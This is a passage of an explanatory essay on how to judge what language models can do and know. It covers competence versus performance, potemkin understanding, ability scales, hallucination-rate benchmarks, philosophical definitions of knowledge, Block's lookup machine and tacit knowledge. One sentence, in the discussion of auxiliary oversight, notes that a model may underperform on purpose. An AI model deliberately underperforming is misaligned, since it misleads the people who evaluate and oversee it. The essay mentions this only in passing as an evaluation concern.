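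Thinking does not change a model's weights, so it counts as a background condition. A model that can name the Boardwalk only after writing a few lines of reasoning can answer the question, whether it recalled the club or worked it out. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe an experimental model that "thinks" by repeating internal steps without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few steps the model favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks". Neither the weights nor the question had changed, so the early failure did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

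A search tool is different because it supplies the answer. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating elaborate software around a model as part of a new model, at least when that software stays fixed across all evaluations. This suits a customer who will only use the complete product, but not a researcher who wants to know what the model can answer alone.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. A native speaker of English may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing that the past tense is "swam". Most people also struggle with the grammatical sentence "The singer the fan the guard stopped adored left" because their memory and attention are limited, not because they don't know the grammar. It means that the guard stopped a fan, the fan adored a singer, and the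 singer left.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should allow for limits that may keep machines from showing what they know, as psychologists already do for infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall but lack the motor control to show it. Allowing for such limits can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only its vocal tract kept it from using language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar.

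Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, and adapting the task to each. The second helps explain a seemingly bizarre mistake, in which some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

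A failure is good evidence of missing competence once researchers have ruled out the likely obstacles. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Trouble perceiving the shapes could not explain the result. Nor could the restricted set of answers, since people had the same two options. Firestone concludes that this difference between the networks and people is probably deep.

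Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's notion of capability, but with a different emphasis. A capability is a fact about what the model would do, while competence is whatever inside the model makes that fact true. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers often warn that a good score may not reflect competence, but seldom that a competent model may score badly.

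One resulting error, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. The cause may instead be an extra demand of the task or too little computation, as with the glow sticks, or interference between mechanisms. For instance, small networks trained on clock arithmetic can develop a general method for adding while answers they memorised earlier still disrupt the results. A model may also underperform on purpose.

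A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to identify an extra demand. In one type of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then tried shuffled alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins D, R, K, B, T, P, M, A. If DRK changes to DRT, then BTP should change to BTA, because the last letter again moves two places. The rule is the same, but the models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy.

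Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the list. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, counting is an auxiliary demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test, and it plausibly meets both conditions. An interpreter that only counted positions would therefore be a fair aid, unlike a search engine in a test of factual recall. If the models still failed with that help, counting would not explain their failure. Lewis and Mitchell are right to question the original puzzles, because a model that has seen the ordinary alphabet many times might complete them without a general grasp of the rule.

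A small change in the test can reverse a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

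The opposite error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general procedure is competent at addition, whereas one that looks up sums in a table is not, because it fails on any sum that the table lacks. By the same standard, a table would be a good way to answer questions about isolated facts, such as the venue of Oasis's first gig, because no general procedure would yield them.

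Competence is also easy to confuse with a particular arrangement of activations. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) studied BERT, an early language model, using 3,600 pairs of concepts. Each pair had one of three kinds of relation, such as part and whole for "wheel" and "car". Gawin trained a probe to identify the relation from BERT's embeddings, the activations that summarise each pair. The probe was right 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Gawin called this BERT's performance, and measured competence by whether pairs with the same relation had similar embeddings overall. The correlation with a perfect grouping was only 0.04. Fine-tuning BERT on the task raised the correlation to 0.77 and accuracy to 90%. Gawin concluded that the original BERT had performance without competence.

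Both of the original measurements were of BERT's activations. Before the fine-tuning, only the probe had sorted pairs by relation. The 79% shows that the embeddings contained information about the relation, which is a claim about the middle level in Marr's scheme, not about behaviour. The low correlation shows that this information did not dominate the embeddings, but a system could still sort the pairs well by using only a few of the numbers in each embedding. Gawin's results are evidence about how BERT arranges information, but they do not establish what it is competent to do.

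### Skills without facts, and facts without skills

A model can have the skill a question requires without already knowing the fact, as when it answers from a singer's biography pasted into the prompt. It could also combine two statements in the biography to work out how old the singer was at their first gig.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that a model's knowledge and reasoning can respond differently to the same change. They tested 16 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, some of which mainly require recalling facts and others mainly reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the reasoning score of 14 models and the knowledge score of nine, but only the gain in reasoning was statistically significant. This does not rule out gains in recall for models specially trained to think. Within a family of models, larger size improved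 knowledge more consistently than reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a multiple-choice score can overstate what a model can do. On a set of science questions, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply in all six models they tested. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. The models could often pick the right answer when it was listed, but many failed to detect that it was missing. Some of the fall may be due to an auxiliary demand, since rejecting every option is a different task from choosing the best one.

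A model can also recite a rule without being able to apply it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme. The researchers call such cases potemkins, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

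Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will both define it wrongly and write faulty haikus. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal whether a person understands the concept. The researchers call such a set a keystone. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant string of text as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct one. A set *S* is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f\** on *S* but not everywhere. Exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

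To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones for the concepts it had defined correctly. The models got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The reported failure rate for classification was 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. Guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so 0.55 corresponds to an error rate of about 28%.

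These results show that defining a concept and using it are separate capabilities in the models tested. They are weaker evidence that the models' understanding was an illusion, because that claim depends on how reliably people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet can also complete one. Some tasks may also have required more than understanding the concept, since a model that processes tokens has no direct access to the sound of a rhyme. This would not explain the errors in game theory, though.

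Training models to reason did not obviously solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3 at classification (0.47 against 0.57, where lower is better) but worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36). In a second, automated procedure, each model wrote further questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halved the published rates to undo their scaling, which gave 0.33 for the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Claude 3.5. A model can score badly on this test by writing a faulty question or misgrading a good answer, as well as by misapplying the concept. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models.

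### Inferring abilities from many tasks

Most tasks need several abilities at once, so a single failure does not show which one was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to find a reward behind a wall in a simulated world. The agent has to understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember where it is and navigate to it. If the agent fails but does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, it probably does not understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

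Burden and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to 68 agents from a competition where agents had to see and reach a reward. The chance of success was roughly the chance of seeing the reward multiplied by the chance of navigating to it, because neither ability can make up for the other. A 45% success rate could come from an agent that sees the reward 90% of the time and reaches it in half of those cases, or from one that sees it half the time and reaches it in 90% of those cases. Varying the reward's size, which mainly tests vision, and its distance, which mainly tests navigation, can distinguish these agents. Bayesian inference then finds the combination of abilities that best fits the whole pattern of successes and failures.

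In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to language models. They defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written description of each level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions.

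To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they selected the questions where no other demand was higher and plotted the success rate at each level. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve and defined ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, the estimated ability in natural science was 4.3. The model got 62% of the selected questions right, but this measure of performance depends on the mix of questions. If the test contained many more questions at level 5, the score would drop below 40% while the estimated ability stayed at 4.3. Ability in this sense should therefore carry over to other tests.

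Two of the scales cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing how much skill it tests. One measures how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other measures volume, since a model that gets 90% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time, even though none is harder than the others.

The profiles separated knowledge from reasoning much as Wang and colleagues' scores did. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, questions about what other people think. The demand ratings also helped to predict which questions a model would get right, something its average score cannot do. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor based on the ratings gave the first a higher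 chance of success about 84% of the time. This fell to 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for unfamiliar benchmarks.

An ability of 4.3 is still weaker than a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, which requires reliable success, not success half the time. The estimate also depends on the prompts and settings that the researchers chose, so a poor prompt could lower it. It is also of little use for predicting whether a model knows a single fact. Of all the scales, knowledge of the social sciences and humanities was the worst at separating questions that models got right from those they got wrong. A model may be able to answer only one of two equally obscure questions about first gigs because of what happened to be in its training text.

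## Knowledge: what must be true of a model for it to know a fact

Someone can be right about something without knowing it. A person who guesses by throwing a dart at a list of Manchester clubs and hits the Boardwalk is right about where Oasis first played but does not know it. According to an analysis whose roots go back to Plato, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have a good reason for believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that someone can meet all three conditions and still be right by luck. Many philosophers have since looked for a further condition that rules out luck, but they have not agreed on one. These conditions were meant for people, and each needs some interpretation before it can apply to a language model.

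### Truth, belief, justification and luck

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on the model. If a historian found a poster for an earlier Oasis gig, no model would ever have known that the band first played at the Boardwalk, even though no weights had changed. When a footballer changes clubs, a model that knew the player's club no longer knows it. Inspecting the weights is therefore not enough to establish that a model knows something, because someone also has to check the fact.

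Belief is harder to define. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. The probability of the sentence itself is not enough, since most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. For example, a model believes in this sense that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk if it gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.54 and no other club more than 0.05. If it gives "Boardwalk" 0.30 and another Manchester club 0.28, it probably doesn't, though the definition sets no threshold.

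A model's preferred answer can also change with the wording of the prompt. It may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Fierro and colleagues point out that many researchers have counted a model as knowing a fact if it fills in a single blank correctly. A researcher who tested only the first prompt would conclude that this model knows the capital of Germany, and would miss the evidence that it has no settled belief.

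Several things might count as a model's justification for an answer. Researchers could trace the answer to training text that states the fact, or the model could give a correct chain of reasoning or cite a source. The model could also give a well-calibrated probability, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. These are not interchangeable, because a model can write a plausible explanation that played no part in producing its answer, and a sentence in the training text may have caused an answer even though the model cannot cite it.

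Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. Some say a person knows something only if they can give a reason for believing it. Others, called reliabilists, require only that the belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so someone who has forgotten where they read about Oasis can still know where the band first played. A language model is in the same position with almost everything it learned in pretraining. If knowledge requires being able to give a reason, the model would know very little without looking things up.

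A model can meet all of these conditions and still be right by luck. In a well-known example, a man sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, but there is a real sheep in the field, hidden from view. His belief that there is a sheep in the field is true, and he has a reason for it, but he is right by accident. Similarly, a language model might have learned the false generalisation that every successful Manchester band made its debut at the Boardwalk. It could reason correctly from that premise and give the right answer, with great confidence, when asked where Oasis made its debut.

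Researchers can detect some lucky answers by removing the part of a question that the answer should depend on. Fierro and colleagues describe a study that discarded facts the model could still predict without critical parts of the input. In a question about Oasis, a researcher could replace the band's name with "a band from Manchester". If the model still answers "the Boardwalk", its original answer may have had nothing to do with Oasis.

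### Rival definitions and their verdicts

Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. The table gives their definitions in words, where *p* is the statement in question.

| Account | A model knows *p* if | Philosopher it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p*, believes everything that follows from *p*, and believes nothing that implies *p* is false | Crispin Sartwell |
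| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and there is a rationale for *p* that people can at least partly interpret | Robert Nozick |
| Knowledge as basic | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Timothy Williamson |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Linda Zagzebski |
| Correct prediction | the model probably meets the true-belief standard for *p* and for the relevant things it would infer from *p* | J. L. Austin |

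They tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, as mammals do, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the true-belief definition the model did not know that they are mammals. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the response correctly listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and noted that they lack others. That was enough for justified true belief. The model also met the correct-prediction definition, because the belief that mammals do not lay eggs gives the right answer for nearly all mammals.

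The contradiction is debatable, because "mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". But the definitions can also disagree when the contradiction is real. Suppose a model confidently and correctly answers that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk in 1991, but also believes that the club opened in 1993. These beliefs contradict each other, so the model does not know where Oasis first played by the true-belief definition. It does know by the justified-true-belief definition if it can explain that the band rehearsed in the club's basement before getting a slot upstairs. Whether it knows by the correct-prediction definition depends on the task, because the wrong opening date is irrelevant to a quiz about Oasis but would matter in a history of Manchester's clubs.

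People applying these three definitions would disagree only about which of the model's other beliefs and explanations matter, not about any of its outputs, so further tests of the model would not settle whether it knows the fact.

Taken literally, the true-belief definition is too strict for anyone to meet. In standard logic, every mathematical theorem follows from any statement, so a model would have to believe every theorem to know any fact, such as where a band played. Newell's knowledge level has the same problem. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing a sample of consequences, but then whether the model counts as knowing the fact depends on the sample. The correct-prediction definition is more practical because it limits the sample to relevant consequences, provided the researcher specifies what they should be relevant to.

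The researchers also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition based on intellectual virtue won agreement from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. It is also among the hardest to apply, because there is no accepted test for whether truthfulness motivates a model. The knowledge-bank definition did worst, and 84% of the philosophers rejected it. If the bank is whatever the model asserts, then even its false assertions count as knowledge under this definition.

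In the 2024 survey, 54% of the philosophers said no when asked whether language models know anything now, and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said yes when asked whether such models could know something in theory. The answers about existing models may be out of date, but the disagreement about definitions does not depend on how good the models are.

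### Knowledge as a guide to action

Another approach starts from what knowledge lets a system do. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast this with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, and explain the difference using the idea of a world model from cognitive science, a structured internal model of things and how they affect one another.

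A model with instrumental knowledge of the first gig could answer questions about it and mention it appropriately in a biography of the band. Someone with worldly knowledge also has some grasp of the club with its stage and basement, the people who practised in the basement and performed on the stage, and what would have been different if the club had closed that summer. Yildirim and Paul treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. They suggest that language models could recover some of it, and that how much will depend on a trade-off between the resources a world model requires and the demands of the task. If so, a model might have a detailed world model for subjects where one helps with its tasks, and little more than phrases for others.

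In 2026 Paul described knowledge as having information and using it to guide action. An encyclopaedia fails this test because it does nothing with the information it contains. A lucky guesser also fails, having no information to use. Whether a language model passes depends partly on whether answering a question counts as an action. A clearer case would be an assistant that plans a walking tour of Manchester for an Oasis fan and includes the site of the Boardwalk because it has the information that the band played its first gig there.

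The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes the sceptical case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2023). When we ask a model where Oasis first played, he would argue, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in human writing. Knowing that "the Boardwalk" is likely to follow the question is different from knowing that Oasis played there. Shanahan does not object to saying that a model stores or encodes knowledge, as long as we mean it in the sense that an encyclopaedia does.

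He considers the reply that a network trained to predict words might develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He answers that believing something, in the full sense, requires being able to distinguish truth from falsehood and to change one's mind in response to evidence from the world. A bare language model only models which words follow which, so its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. He limits this claim to the bare model because a larger system that can consult outside sources or receive camera images has some contact with the world.

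Shanahan's argument is weakest where it infers what a model's mechanisms can be sensitive to from what the model was trained to do. A cash register that switches transistors on and off is also adding, and a model that predicts words may also be using information about Oasis to do so. In the case of the Volvo bus, a probe ranked the right answer first although the model itself ranked "BMW" higher, which is evidence that the activations can reflect truth at least partly. Developers also now reward some models for correct answers, which directly favours truth over likely wording.

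Shanahan has a stronger argument about changing one's mind. A model answering a closed-book question can't check its answer, but neither can a quiz contestant, and we still say the contestant knows the answer. Shanahan may have in mind that the contestant could check it after the quiz. If so, a model with a search tool meets much of his requirement, even when it answers without the tool.

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to Yildirim and Paul's proposal partly because it treats language models as agents. They see these systems as models instead. A computer model of the weather can produce an accurate forecast, but nobody would say that it knows it will rain. The objection is strongest against a model that only continues text. It is weaker against an assistant that searches, plans and acts on the results, although critics could still deny that such an assistant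 is an agent.

### Guesses and right answers

A model can be right by luck, so a right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge if the model guesses freely. Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing can only help. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a difficult, closed-book test of factual recall that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

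The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that are false. The denominator therefore leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, answers 4 partially and declines 18, its rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%.

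Around the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Other leading models guess much more. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test, with 68% of the questions answered correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54. By the same arithmetic, it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly but less than 5% incorrectly.

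Rates can change quickly between models from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with the November figures.

Calling these wrong answers guesses is an assumption, because a model may have learned a falsehood from its training text and be repeating it with confidence, as a person might repeat a popular myth. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because the test counts them as correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses at the other 40. If a tenth of its guesses are right, it gets 64 questions right, four of them by luck. If each question has four options and the model guesses at random, it gets 70 right on average, 10 of them by luck.

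A model that declines more often does not necessarily know more, because it may also decline questions it would have answered correctly. It is also not obvious that knowing a fact requires being aware that one knows it. A nervous pupil may get every date right in a history test while insisting that every answer is a guess, and many people would say that the pupil knew the dates. A low rate of wrong answers mainly makes a model's correct answers more trustworthy.

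Researchers can make lucky guesses very unlikely by asking about the same fact many times and in many ways. A model that names the Boardwalk in answer to fifty different questions about where Oasis first played is not guessing. But if knowing a fact depends on how the model produces its answers, the model may still not know it.

### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to show that no amount of good behaviour is enough for intelligence. His target in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981, was an improved version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. On the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whether or not anyone ever makes them. Block's argument runs as follows:

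1. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that a person could type in an hour.
2. A very large and clever team could, in principle, list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could use this list to converse. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge's reply, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
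4. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type during the hour.
5. The machine has no intelligence, because it only searches a list, and a programmer thought of every clever reply in it.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. He estimates that an hour of conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But the view that intelligence is simply a capacity for sensible replies is a claim about what intelligence means, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it.

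A defender of the test could add a requirement that an intelligent system not work by searching an impossibly long list. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new requirement concerns what happens inside the system. His argument rules out only that kind of process, and he does not require all intelligent beings to work as people do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but processed information differently, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

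The argument is less decisive for knowledge. If the programmers did their work well, the machine would answer "the Boardwalk" however the judge asked about Oasis's first gig. To show that correct behaviour is not enough for knowledge, we would need to replace the fifth step with the claim that the machine does not know where Oasis first played. That claim is easier to dispute, since people readily say that a database knows things. The best reason to accept it is that nothing in the machine corresponds to the fact. The list contains a vast number of separate conversations that mention the Boardwalk, and someone could change the club's name in one of them without affecting the others.

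The size of the list does matter for actual language models. A model with a trillion weights could not store nearly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so if it replies sensibly to remarks that nobody has made before, it must be using something more compact than a list of whole conversations. But there may be only a few hundred common ways to ask where Oasis first played, and a model could conceivably have learned a separate response to each. Sensible replies on a wide range of topics are therefore strong evidence against a lookup table for conversation in general, but much weaker evidence about how a model handles a single fact.

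### Conformity, tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of what a lookup table lacks, which distinguishes three grades of knowing a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) extends these grades to facts and applies the account to language models.

The weakest grade is conformity. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. One system can conform to several rules at once. Suppose a network correctly sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and all the cats have pointy ears and slitted pupils while all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils. Its answers fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils could show which rule its answers fit, but the result would still describe only the network's behaviour.

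The strongest grade is explicit knowledge, in which the system contains a statement of the rule or fact and consults it. A question-answering program might store the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" in a database and return "the Boardwalk" because it found that sentence. A programmer who understands the system can find and read the stored fact.

Tacit knowledge falls between the two. There is no sentence to read off, but a common internal cause lies behind all the behaviour that fits the rule. Davies gives three conditions for it:

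- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs must be about something. A question about Oasis and the name of a club clearly qualify.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several inputs lead to outputs that follow the same pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the system must be involved in all of them. Davies calls this a "causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that belong together must share some internal property that makes the system send them through that mechanism. Here "syntactic" refers to the physical form of the input inside the system and has nothing to do with grammar.

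Two small networks show why causal systematicity matters. Both answer "the Boardwalk" to "Where did Oasis play its first gig?", "Which club hosted Oasis's debut?" and "Oasis first performed live at". In one network, all three inputs activate the same component, which leads to the answer. The other has memorised the three pairs separately, with a separate path from input to output for each. An observer who saw only these answers could not tell the networks apart.

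An intervention could tell the two networks apart. If a researcher alters the shared component in the systematic network so that it leads to another club's name, all three answers change, whereas altering one path in the other network changes only one answer. Budding uses this to respond to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which of several unwritten rules guides a speaker when all of them fit the speaker's behaviour. Rules that fit the same behaviour may predict different results when someone changes the system's internal parts.

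Block's machine fails this test even in a more compact version he describes, which stores conversations as a branching tree. Conversations that open with the same words share a branch, so the machine does have common causes, but these depend on the wording, not the meaning. Two questions about Oasis's debut share no branch if they begin with different words.

Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) gives an example of a useful description of a program that contains no such sentence. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to an opponent, who could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none was anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the rest of the program's workings.

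The example shows that the program lacked explicit knowledge of the rule, or more exactly an explicit belief in it, since bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess. It does not show which of the other grades applies. Suppose the program gave positions a higher score when its pieces could reach more squares. Because the queen is the most mobile piece, this scoring method could be the common cause of early queen moves in many different games. If the program instead had a long list of opening moves, many of which happened to involve the queen, it would only conform to the rule. Dennett's opponent could exploit the habit in either case, but a programmer could remove it with one change to the scoring method, whereas the list would need many changes.

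### Whether language models have tacit knowledge

Davies denied that a neural network could have tacit knowledge if it represents a word or concept as a pattern across many units that varies with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Davies concluded that inputs about the same thing need not share any property. Without a shared property, the network is not guaranteed to process them through the same mechanism, so it fails the condition of syntactic structure and, as a result, that of causal systematicity.

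Budding argues that this condition is stricter than necessary. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Inputs about the same thing therefore need only have patterns close enough that the model processes them in the same way, even if the patterns are not identical.

Inputs that share a word allow a simpler reply. Before attention brings in context, the token for "coffee" has the same embedding in every sentence, apart from information about its position, so to that extent the identical property Davies wanted does exist. Budding's weaker condition is still necessary for questions that use different words, such as one that mentions "Liam Gallagher's first band" instead of Oasis. But closeness alone cannot be sufficient. "Oasis" and "Blur", both names of 1990s British bands, probably have similar embeddings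 too, and a model that treated them alike would give the wrong venue for at least one. The model has to group together different ways of referring to Oasis while keeping Oasis apart from other bands.

Whether a model does this is an empirical question. Budding's main evidence is a set of experiments in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers to reworded prompts usually changed too, while most unrelated answers did not. This is roughly what Davies's account predicts if there is a causal common factor. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to rewordings and sometimes affected other facts. Other researchers also found that edits in different places could work about as well, so a successful edit may not show where the common factor is. The experiments used GPT-J, an early language model.

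Whether a model tacitly knows a fact always depends on which inputs are considered. A model might have one mechanism that handles every way of asking where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk. It would then be causally systematic for questions that go from the band to the club, but not for questions in the other direction. Someone who claims that a model tacitly knows a fact should therefore say which questions the common cause covers.

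Budding points out that the word "tacit" is also ambiguous. It could mean that finding out what a mechanism represents takes special tools and a lot of work, or that nobody could describe what it represents even in principle. In the first sense, a model's tacit knowledge could become explicit when researchers develop better tools, without any change to the model. Budding's argument relies only on the common cause, so it does not depend on how one separates tacit from explicit knowledge.

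A more basic complaint is that tacit knowledge is not knowledge at all. Linguists say that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar, but most speakers lack the concepts needed to state those rules. By contrast, knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a country and a capital are. Budding acknowledges the complaint but sets it aside, and uses the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies and some AI researchers do. The claim Budding defends is about the causes of a model's behaviour.

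Davies's conditions also don't require truth or justification. A model would meet them even if a single mechanism made it name the wrong club in response to every question about Oasis's debut. A common internal cause is therefore better understood as a possible basis for belief. To count as knowledge, the belief would also have to be true and, on most accounts, meet some further condition.

It may be incomplete even as an account of belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that beliefs differ from tacit states because a person can put beliefs to many uses. Someone who believes that a liquid is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or slip it into an enemy's tea, depending on what else they believe and want. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food has a state that serves only one purpose. Tacit knowledge of grammar seems closer to the rat's state, since people use it only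 to speak and understand a language.

In Evans's terms, a fact stored in a language model could resemble either the rat's aversion or a belief. Suppose a model answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis played their first gig. If the mechanism that produces this answer operates only when a prompt asks for that venue, it resembles the rat's aversion. It is much more like a belief if it also leads the model to correct a user who names another club, include the Boardwalk in a tour of Manchester, and work out that the band played there before it had a record deal. To find out, researchers would have to test whether one internal cause contributes to all of these tasks, not only to different wordings of one question.

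## Representation: when information in a model's activations counts as something it uses

Following Evans's distinction between beliefs and the rat's aversion, researchers look for one internal cause that contributes to many tasks. They have to find the state that carries "the Boardwalk" among thousands of unlabelled numbers before they can alter it and see what changes. They usually use a linear probe to find it.

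### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The *a*'s are the activations at one position in one layer. The *w*'s and *b* are parameters of the probe, not the model, and the researcher fits them to labelled examples. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

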